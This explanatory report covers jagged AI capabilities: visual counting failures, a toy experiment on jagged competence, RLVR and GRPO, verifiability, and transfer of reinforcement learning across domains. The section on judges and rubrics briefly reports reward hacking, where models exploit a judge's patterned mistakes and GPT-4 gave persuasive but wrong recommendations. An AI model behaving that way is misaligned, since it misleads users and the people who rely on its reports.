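Images go through a similar conversion. An encoder, usually a separate neural network, turns a picture into lists of numbers that the language model receives alongside the text. Many encoders were trained to match pictures with captions. *CountVideoBench* (2026) links this training to poor counting, because matching captions rarely requires an exact count. For example, the caption "sheep in a field" fits a photo of eight sheep as well as a photo of nine.

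People can far outperform models on tasks that require looking back at an image repeatedly. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote 17 kinds of these tasks, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting separate fields in an aerial photo. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items, taking about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Every model scored zero when asked to follow one curve and list, in order, the others it crossed. On this and two similar tasks, the models usually went wrong within the first step or two.

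Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per item. Writing and running image-processing code helped much more, bringing Claude Fable 5's score to 50.6%, but took about 14 minutes per item. The code often failed on realistic textures, and the models didn't detect the errors. In one maze, the program classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted the resulting route even though a glance at the image would have ruled it out.

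Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks so that a short description of the picture would not be enough to answer them, and included only five items of each kind, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models handle ordinary photographs. The newest models match people on some visual tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs of flats, Gemini 4 Carbon tied the human score of 0.586. But Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes simple questions that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each got wrong on all three attempts, such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf that has gaps. These examples were hand-picked, so they show only that such failures still occur.

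Several experiments suggest that the detail is lost after the encoder. They use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular quantity from a network's internal values. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model could count up to 99 characters in text but failed to count objects in images once there were more than 49, the most in its training images. A probe on the image signal still recovered the right number, but the count degraded in the layers of the language model.

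*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found the same kind of gap in ready-made models. Probes on the encoders of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B recovered exact counts for 61.7% and 44.7% of objects, while the models themselves answered correctly for 3% and 4%. Training only the language model, with the encoder frozen, raised accuracy on one task to 68.6%. Probes can mislead because they may detect something that is only correlated with the quantity of interest. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) suggests that probes for predicting a model's errors may have been detecting cluttered scenes. But clutter alone is unlikely to reveal an exact count, and the retraining result doesn't depend on a probe's accuracy. At least in these models, much of the trouble seems to be in using visual information that the encoder already captures.

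Clock reading shows how perception and data frequency interact. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels and often fail when it stops short of them, as an hour hand does. Many models also answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, according to *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025). Advertisements usually show watches set to about that time, so the models are probably defaulting to a common answer in this case too.

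Models have also become much better at reading clocks. On ClockBench, a set of analogue clock faces, the best model read 13.3% correctly in September 2025 and 66.7% a year later, against about 90% for people (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). Illingworth attributes the improvement to the benchmark itself and the ease of generating labelled clocks. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) also notes that targeted data or extra training can improve dial reading. Developers can greatly reduce a visual weakness of this kind if they work on it.

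### An experiment with two known layers

It is hard to tell why information present in a large model doesn't reach the answer, because nobody knows exactly what the model has to compute along the way. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by using a task simple enough that he knew the right result at every step. He defines "jagged competence" as low average error combined with failures on particular inputs, without reference to human skills.

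The task works like a small game. In each round, four weights go onto a board with five slots. The first layer, A, consists of adding up the weights in each slot. The second layer, B, is to predict what kind of board comes next, and for this only slot 1 matters. Measured in twelfths of a unit, a slot-1 total of 12 or less makes a board low, 24 or more makes it high, and anything in between makes it neutral. A high board turns a switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds for the next board:

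| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Two identical neutral boards can therefore need different predictions, depending on what came before them.

Tsiokos trained small networks on B alone, repeating each run from three random starting points. The networks received the weights but not the totals. He then used probes to test which totals he could read from the networks' internal values, and found that the networks had learned the parts of A that B required. For slot 1, the probes' accuracy rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% after it. For the other four slots, it fell from about 30% to 5–10%. Part of that fall comes from how the probe treated rare totals. A more flexible probe could still read these four totals about 38% of the time, down from 60% before training, so the networks may not have discarded the information.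 In a different version of the game, where predictions depended on all five slots, probes read every total with 88–95% accuracy.

The networks' average error on B was less than one-thirtieth of the pass mark. But on sequences Tsiokos constructed to test whether the networks kept track of the switch, each network's worst error was about 0.25. He measured this error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The two rows of the table are ½(¼ + 0 + ¼) = 0.25 apart, so the worst predictions were about as far off as if the network had the switch in the wrong position.

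Other failures came from misreading the current board. In a later round of experiments, Tsiokos ran three networks on all 24,435 possible boards, and they misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of them. Of these 473 errors, 433 were on boards with slot-1 totals very close to one of the two cutoffs, although such boards make up less than 4% of all boards.

He examined 162 selected sequences to find out how many failures the misreads explain. The networks did acceptably on 120. Of the 42 failures, 20 coincided with a misread of the current board, 3 were linked to carrying information from one round to the next, and 19 had no identified cause. An imperfect grasp of A therefore accounts for at most about half of these failures, even if the misreads caused all the failures they coincided with.

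Tsiokos then tested how the totals reach the prediction. He trained some networks to report the totals as well, but the part that made the prediction didn't receive those reports. Connecting the reports to that part cut misreads from 331, 725 and 637 in the three networks to 117, 43 and 39. When he supplied exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, the networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards, compared with 317, 121 and 10 when he supplied the same totals as plain fractions. As with letters and tokens, the same information was much easier to use in one form than in another. Even with exact totals in the better format, two of the three networks failed at least one of the study's tests.

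Gaps in the training data can't explain these differences, because the networks in each comparison had the same data. The study therefore complements the quanta model, which is mainly about how often a skill comes up. But the networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. The counting experiments suggest that they sometimes do.

### Working without lasting memory

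New training can also damage skills a network already has. Tsiokos started with three networks that computed the totals correctly on all 1,555 test sequences, then continued training them on the prediction alone. After a single update, the networks got 393, 5 and 518 sequences right. With a learning rate ten times smaller, they still got 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 right.

The risk of such damage is one reason developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed after release instead of letting it learn from each user. The released model has only what it learned in training and whatever is in the current session. New employees gradually find out which client hates phone calls and which spreadsheet is out of date, but a model starts every session without these details unless somebody has written them down and passed them on. It can therefore know more law or accounting than anyone in an office and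 still be worse at that office's routine work.

Illingworth writes that Claude suggested he set up a chat server for his newsletter's paying subscribers and called it low maintenance. He knew from twenty years of running communities that it would need hundreds of active members and his own constant presence. He adds that a model's arithmetic is flawless once you tell it how many hours you have, so in this case Claude lacked information more than ability.

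Better memory can raise scores a lot without any change to the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public puzzles when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted the history as it grew. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so most of the apparent gap with people came from what the model could retain. However, these puzzles test memory within a single game, so they are weak evidence about memory over months in a job.

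Letting models keep notes comes closer to learning on the job. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated robot and practises every task five times. It then moves to ten scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. Models in Blueprint-Bench 2 also carry a notepad from one flat to the next. Measuring how well notes make up for missing memory would require running the same models without notes and, ideally, letting people practise for the same number of rounds.

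## How reinforcement learning raises skills whose results can be checked

Pretraining gives a model some ability at a very wide range of tasks. Reinforcement learning then improves a much smaller set of them, often by a lot. In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-4B got 15.9% of its answers right on five sets of competition mathematics problems before this training and 38.4% after it. This training requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often do that automatically.

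### One step of training

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples. In the first, the model adds up all the primes below 20, writes out its working and puts the result in a box. The program gives a reward of 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs the code on a few inputs with known outputs. The program doesn't check how the model reached its answer in either case.

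Many researchers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For a single problem, one step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers. They differ because it picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The training software computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
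4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is its reward, m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. Then m = 0.25 and s = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. With only one correct answer out of eight, its advantage would be +2.65, while with seven correct, each would get just +0.38. A rare success therefore changes the model much more than a routine one.

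The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training also makes any pointless steps in a correct solution more probable. Over many problems this should mostly average out, because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls such groups of attempts zero-advantage groups. They are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. If it solves the problem once in a thousand, fewer than 1% will.

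In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to train models on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and lines). Their smaller models solved none of the puzzles in 16 attempts, which left nothing to train on, so they had to use larger ones. In all their training data, they kept only problems that the model both solved and failed at least once in 16 attempts.

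Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a checker to produce the reward. No program can check whether a eulogy is moving, or whether a piece of advice would have saved a struggling shop, so RLVR can't train a model on such tasks unless somebody finds another source of rewards.

### Why checkable skills pull ahead

Automatic checks take little effort to run, so a model can practise a checkable task far more than other tasks. Lambert notes that ordinary training on example answers goes through the data once or twice, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

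The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is verifiable to the extent that:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
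- it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are, beyond right or wrong.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, or much harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Developers can also make some tasks trivial to check, for example by writing an answer key for a competition problem or good tests for a programming problem. Wei expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks, creating a "jagged edge of intelligence".

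Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he points out, benchmarks that are hard to score are unlikely to become popular. AI's measured successes would therefore be mostly on checkable tasks even if AI were improving just as fast at everything else. A better argument, which doesn't depend on benchmarks, is that a model gets more useful practice when its results can be checked easily and accurately.

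Verifiability alone can't explain which skills lag, though. The car-wash question, counting the r's in "strawberry", reading a clock and following a rope through a tangle all have one right answer that a program could check instantly. Models failed at these for a long time even though the tasks meet nearly every condition on Wei's list.

Karpathy's account covers more of these cases. In November 2025 he argued that AI improves fastest at tasks it can practise. Each new attempt must be able to start from scratch, many attempts must be practical, and something must be able to reward them. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentary on his April 2026 talk, therefore uses verifiability to predict what AI will automate next. In the talk, Karpathy added an economic cause. The leading companies build practice problems for skills that bring in revenue, such as writing working code, rather than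 for skills few customers would pay for, such as advising someone on how to get to a car wash.

This is an outsider's inference, since companies don't publish lists of what they train on. It fits the history of clock reading, where models improved quickly after a benchmark drew attention to the weakness. It also implies that many gaps are easy to close once a company cares about them, so a failure at a checkable task is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do a year later.

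### The gap between practice and the real task

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026), technology journalist Timothy Lee uses an idea from robotics to help explain why companies can't simply build practice problems for every lucrative job. The idea is the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates. The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk entirely in simulation, collecting years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk without further changes. But researchers who tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail by trial and error got an awkward grip.

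Unlike a floor, a hammer moves in the hand, so a simulation of hammering has to get all the forces and frictions right. If it is slightly off, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulation. Lee thinks most valuable physical tasks are more like hammering.

Lee sees the same pattern in work done on computers. The rules of Go are the same in practice games as in real matches, so AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, could become superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. Programming languages also have exact rules. But lawyers, architects and salespeople deal with other people, whom nobody can simulate well. He therefore doubts that AI will cause the mass disruption many people expect in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

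Wei's list should also include how closely the training exercise matches the real task, because even an exercise with a perfect checker may teach the wrong skill. For example, a company could train a sales model against another model that plays the customer, and record exactly how often it makes a sale. The sales model would become good at selling to that model, but its pitch might fail with people, as the simulated grip did with a real hammer.

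Programming may be less of an exception than Lee suggests. A language's rules determine what a program does, but not whether it does what the user wanted or how it handles real traffic. This may partly explain why OpenAI's agents do so much worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. The gap is probably small for a well-specified function and much larger for a system that thousands of people use.

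### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Mathematics is the clearest strength so far. Lee observes that language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago and have this year solved some of the hardest problems in the discipline. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, a remarkably high rate for research problems.

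Lee credits Lean, a language in which mathematicians can write proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. With Lean, a developer can reward a model for a valid proof without already knowing one, which isn't possible with an answer key. A proof that passes is very likely to satisfy human mathematicians, so the training task is very close to the real one.

This explanation is plausible, but little is public about which training produced the results. Better pretraining, longer reasoning or a large number of attempts may have mattered as much as rewards from Lean. About 45% of the October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Exact checking was therefore a large part of the effort, but we can't infer from this how the model learned to find the proofs. The results show that models can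 reach a very high level of skill in a field where answers can be checked, but they are much weaker evidence that checking caused the improvement.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To test this, they give the trained model and its base model (the same model before RLVR) many attempts at each problem. They then compare the two models' pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

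In an invented example, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is over 99%, because 64 attempts almost always include a success. After training, the model solves six of the problems every time and the other four never. It now scores 60% for any number of attempts, which is well above its old pass@1 but well below its old pass@64.

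In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They repeatedly found that the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

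Yue and colleagues also found that a base model could solve nearly every problem its trained version could on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. They concluded that RLVR makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, expanded that range.

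Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, took the counting further, with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem. They sorted correct solutions by whether the model could find them before training, after it or both:

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
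| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Luck can't easily explain the first row, where losses are more than three times the gains. If a solution is so rare that a model may miss it even in thousands of attempts, luck should produce about as many gains as losses. But the first column shows that Skywork-OR1-7B kept about 97% of what it could already solve and Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B about 99%, so the narrowing is real but slight. Training also brought some gains, which for OLMo, the weakest of these models, made up a tenth of everything it could solve afterward.

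### A reply about lucky guesses

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that pass@k counts an answer as correct even if the reasoning behind it is nonsense. This matters a lot on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

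They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) to be correct. When they applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues had also tested, the crossover on the 2024 and 2025 AIME disappeared, and the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward that ignores the reasoning can still improve it. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If a share p of the model's attempts reason correctly, the average advantages in a large group are

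(1 − p)(α − β)/s for correct reasoning and −p(α − β)/s for faulty reasoning.

As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. For example, if α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the values are about +1.46 and −0.36. The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail when a model has picked up a bad habit that happens to give right answers. Training may then strengthen the habit. The result also covers only the training problems and is not guaranteed for new ones.

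The reply weakens the case for a narrowing on mathematics but doesn't refute it. There were too many solutions to mark by hand, so a small AI model judged the reasoning. That model had been trained on the output of a reasoning model, and its verdicts may have been biased toward the style that RLVR produces. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and inspected some verdicts themselves, which reduces random errors more than a consistent bias. Yue and colleagues had also read some solutions. They found at least one sound solution for five of six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, but six problems is a very small sample.

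Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing is a poor explanation because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a fluke. Wen and colleagues found no improvement on Minerva. They suspect this is because it includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

### Why thirty problems can't settle it

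Other tests are too small to support either side. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model with its RLVR-trained version on 30 problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. He concluded that RL "sharpens" and "does not expand", and cancelled a longer training run for that reason.

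The score fell by only one problem, from 20 solved to 19. If training had no effect on which problems the model can solve, a one-problem change due to chance would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by more than one problem.

Verma puts more weight on the ten problems that neither the base model nor the trained model could solve. But if RLVR made one in five of the problems the base model couldn't solve solvable, a test with ten of them would still show no gains about 11% of the time. The test was a sensible way to decide how to spend a small budget, and Verma warns that 30 problems don't give a precise estimate and that other training methods may behave differently.

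### What the training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied how RLVR changes a model's answers. They had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the RLVR-trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens. The base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%, so the replacements produced 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%.

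This suggests that the base model could already carry out most of the steps and needed help choosing between them. In further support, Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on just eight mathematics problems, and its score on a 500-problem test rose by about 30 percentage points. Eight problems can't contain much mathematics that the model didn't already know. Still, choosing well is a skill. The borrowed tokens nearly doubled the average length of the solutions, so they changed the course of the argument, not just its wording.

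The narrowing also depends on how developers train the model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reported less narrowing on the 2026 AIME when training optimised for success in several attempts rather than one. Cai and colleagues targeted the zero-advantage groups. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems at the limit of the model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them and then ran ordinary RLVR. Averaged over five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, compared with 0.5 points below after plain RLVR. The teacher supplied what the model couldn't find by itself, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' result on distillation and shows that the limit isn't permanent.

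RLVR, as researchers usually run it on small models, seems mainly to make existing skills more reliable, though models also gain some new solutions and lose others. This seems unlikely to explain the autumn's proofs of open problems, which a base model would presumably not have found in a few hundred attempts. But nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison, because the model is unreleased.

Whether RLVR teaches models new skills or makes existing ones more reliable has limited bearing on jaggedness, because both sides agree that it greatly improves the first attempt on the skills it trains, and the first attempt is usually what a user gets. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. A model that gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time finishes without a mistake in about 35% of cases, but at 99% per step it does so in about 90%. RLVR can therefore turn a skill the model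 already had, but performed too unreliably to be useful, into one of its strengths.

### Rewards from judges and rubrics

Developers can also train models on work that no program can check exactly. Before RLVR, they were already doing this with reward models, which learn from people's preferences to predict which answers people will like. In Lambert's example, a reward model scores an explanation of opportunity cost for qualities such as clarity and helpfulness.

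A newer option is to write a rubric, a list of items a good answer should include, and have a language model judge how many of them each answer includes. The formula for the advantage stays the same. If four answers include 20%, 40%, 40% and 60% of the items, their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Partial marks are more useful than a strict check when every answer in a group fails, because they can still separate better answers from worse ones.

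Grading by a judge with a rubric doesn't work as well as exact checking, because training makes a model better at whatever earns marks. If it did, the verifiability argument would be much weaker. In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 made recommendations more persuasive but more often wrong. A judge that gave marks for coherence would have rewarded such recommendations, and training would have produced more of them. A rubric helps only to the extent that its author knows what to ask for and the judge can tell whether it is there.

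Rahman and colleagues tested how much error training can tolerate by giving some of the training problems wrong answer keys. Qwen models' results held up well in mathematics and science, which had featured heavily in their pretraining. Their results on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, got worse once half the keys were wrong. So did the mathematics results of Llama models, which had less mathematical pretraining. The Llama models reached full marks on their training problems sooner than Qwen but improved less on new ones, apparently because they memorised answers instead of working them out.

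First training Llama on worked reasoning fixed much of this. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes teaching models to reason from experts' demonstrations when a task has no checker. Both approaches need people or stronger models to produce good examples, which costs more than checking answers with a program.

A judge's mistakes are probably more harmful than wrong answer keys, because they often follow a pattern that a model can learn to exploit. The experiment still suggests that imperfect rewards work best where pretraining has already made a model strong. Judges and rubrics may therefore extend RL to many more kinds of work while the model's weakest skills continue to lag.

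## Whether reinforcement learning in one domain helps or harms others

Practice at mathematics could make a model better at law, leave its legal skills as they were or damage them. People who say that reinforcement learning (RL) has made jaggedness worse may therefore mean different things:

- Other skills fell. The model is worse at law than it was before it practised mathematics.
- Other skills rose by less than the trained ones, so the gap widened.
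- Failures became harder to foresee, because success on one task, or the model's own stated confidence, became a poorer guide to success on the next.

The gap between two skills can widen even if neither gets worse. Suppose we compare a model with a group of people, and it starts at their average in both mathematics and law. Training then raises its mathematics score by 2 of the group's standard deviations and its law score by 0.2. A lawyer would find the new model slightly more useful than the old one, but the gap has grown from 0 to 1.8 standard deviations.

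The same gains could also make a model less uneven. If it had started 2 standard deviations below people at mathematics and level with them at law, it would have ended level with them at mathematics and 0.2 standard deviations above them at law. Language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago, so RL on mathematics may well have made their abilities more even at first and less even later.

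Researchers who test for transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks not included in training, rarely have human scores for comparison, so they report changes in percentage points. These changes show whether a skill declined, but they only roughly measure the gap between skills, because ten points may be easy to gain on one test and hard on another.

### Eighteen open models and their base models

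The broadest comparison comes from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*. They searched 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 18 that had gone through RL on disclosed data. These models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For most, the RL data covered mathematics, code or both, and for a few it covered finance, chat or following instructions.

They tested each model and its base model on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in code and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. On average, accuracy rose 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell 3.19 points elsewhere.

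These averages suggest a simple trade, but few of the models fit it. Sorting the 18 by the direction of each change gives:

| | Other domains rose | Other domains fell |
|---|---|---|
| Trained domains rose | 4 | 6 |
| Trained domains fell | 2 | 6 |

Only six of the 18 models improved in their trained domains and got worse in the others. Eight got worse even in their trained domains. The average loss outside the trained domains comes entirely from three models that lost between 23 and 28 points there. The other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points. More often, in 13 models, the gap between trained and other domains widened because scores in the trained domains rose more or fell less.

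Some of the largest changes may have little to do with reasoning. Fino1-8B, one of the three models with big losses, was trained with RL on financial questions, and its score on the medical benchmark PubMedQA fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. PubMedQA answers are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing should score about 33%. A score of 3% suggests that even before the RL, the grading software couldn't find a valid answer in most of the responses. On TabFact, where each statement is either true or false, the same model fell from 64% to 48%, which is about what random guessing would score. The model could have lost a skill, or more of its answers could have been unreadable to the software.

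The results look less alarming when grouped by subject. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, while their scores on knowledge-intensive tasks fell by only 0.27. The gap between these subjects widened almost entirely because the models improved at mathematics and code.

### Training on one subject at a time

The 18 models differ in their data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with identical settings, on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in code or in knowledge-intensive reasoning. For the last set, they used another model to remove questions that involved mathematics or code or only required recalling a fact. The results were:

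| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge-intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | rose | rose | fell |
| Code | less consistent gain | rose | fell |
| Knowledge-intensive | rose | no clear change | fell |

Training on mathematics improved performance in code, and training on code improved performance in mathematics by a smaller amount. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found the same asymmetry when training models to pick the best of the candidate answers. One reason it gives for the smaller gains in code is that program tests are a noisier signal than checks on mathematical answers, since a faulty program can pass a short list of tests.

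The third run is odd because it made the model worse at the subject it was trained on. Hu and colleagues suggest that legal, medical and financial questions have too little in common for practice at some to help with others. They may be right, but a run that didn't improve the model even in its training subject is weak evidence about what successful training in these subjects would do.

They then repeated the mathematics run with a different algorithm, DAPO, and with a different starting model:

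| Starting model and algorithm | Mathematics | Other domains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 | 4.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO | +3.96 | −1.27 | 5.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 | 5.06 |

The gap is nearly the same in all three rows, but performance in the other domains fell in two and rose in one. Whether training on mathematics harms performance in other domains seems to depend on the starting model.

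The gap also grew during training and levelled off after about one pass through the data. Hu and colleagues report that it grows with model size as well, but their results are too erratic to show a steady trend. Among three coding models trained with the same method, the gap was −8.8 points at 3 billion parameters, 53.4 at 7 billion and 0.7 at 14 billion.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a similar experiment with smaller sets of 5,000 problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model fresh from pretraining, on mathematics, science, other puzzles or one kind of logic problem, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

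| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every change was a gain, and each subject improved most when the model trained on problems from that subject. Training on almost any subject improved mathematics, but logic and puzzles improved a lot only with direct training. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned plenty of mathematics in pretraining, but much less about logic and puzzles, and that any reasoning practice could bring out the mathematics.

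Much of the apparent transfer to science could come from the model learning to finish with a valid answer. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but the model started at about 10%. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6% and training on logic raised it to 21.5%, both still worse than guessing.

This may also explain why Yang and colleagues saw gains everywhere and Hu and colleagues often didn't. Hu and colleagues mostly started with models that could already follow instructions and give coherent answers, so those models had less to gain from learning how to answer and more existing ability to lose.

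Transfer within a subject is less controversial. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model practised finding counterexamples to mathematical statements. Imitating worked examples raised its score on a general test of 500 mathematics problems from 13% to 55%, and RL then raised it to 65%.

### RL compared with supervised training

Developers can also teach mathematics by supervised training on worked solutions, of which distillation is one form. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base. The RL version earned a reward for each correct final answer, and the supervised version copied correct solutions from a larger model. Each figure below is an average of four benchmarks:

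| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the RL model's average on other reasoning, but the four scores beside it average 51.0.)

Supervised training cut the score on tasks such as conversation and following instructions by more than half. RL on mathematics raised the score on all eight benchmarks outside mathematics, which is good evidence that it need not damage other skills. The results also fit a widening gap, because scores rose by 26.1 points in mathematics but only 7.5 points on tasks needing little reasoning.

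Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index. For each group of benchmarks g, they compute the average proportional gain, ΔR_g, and divide it by the gain in mathematics:

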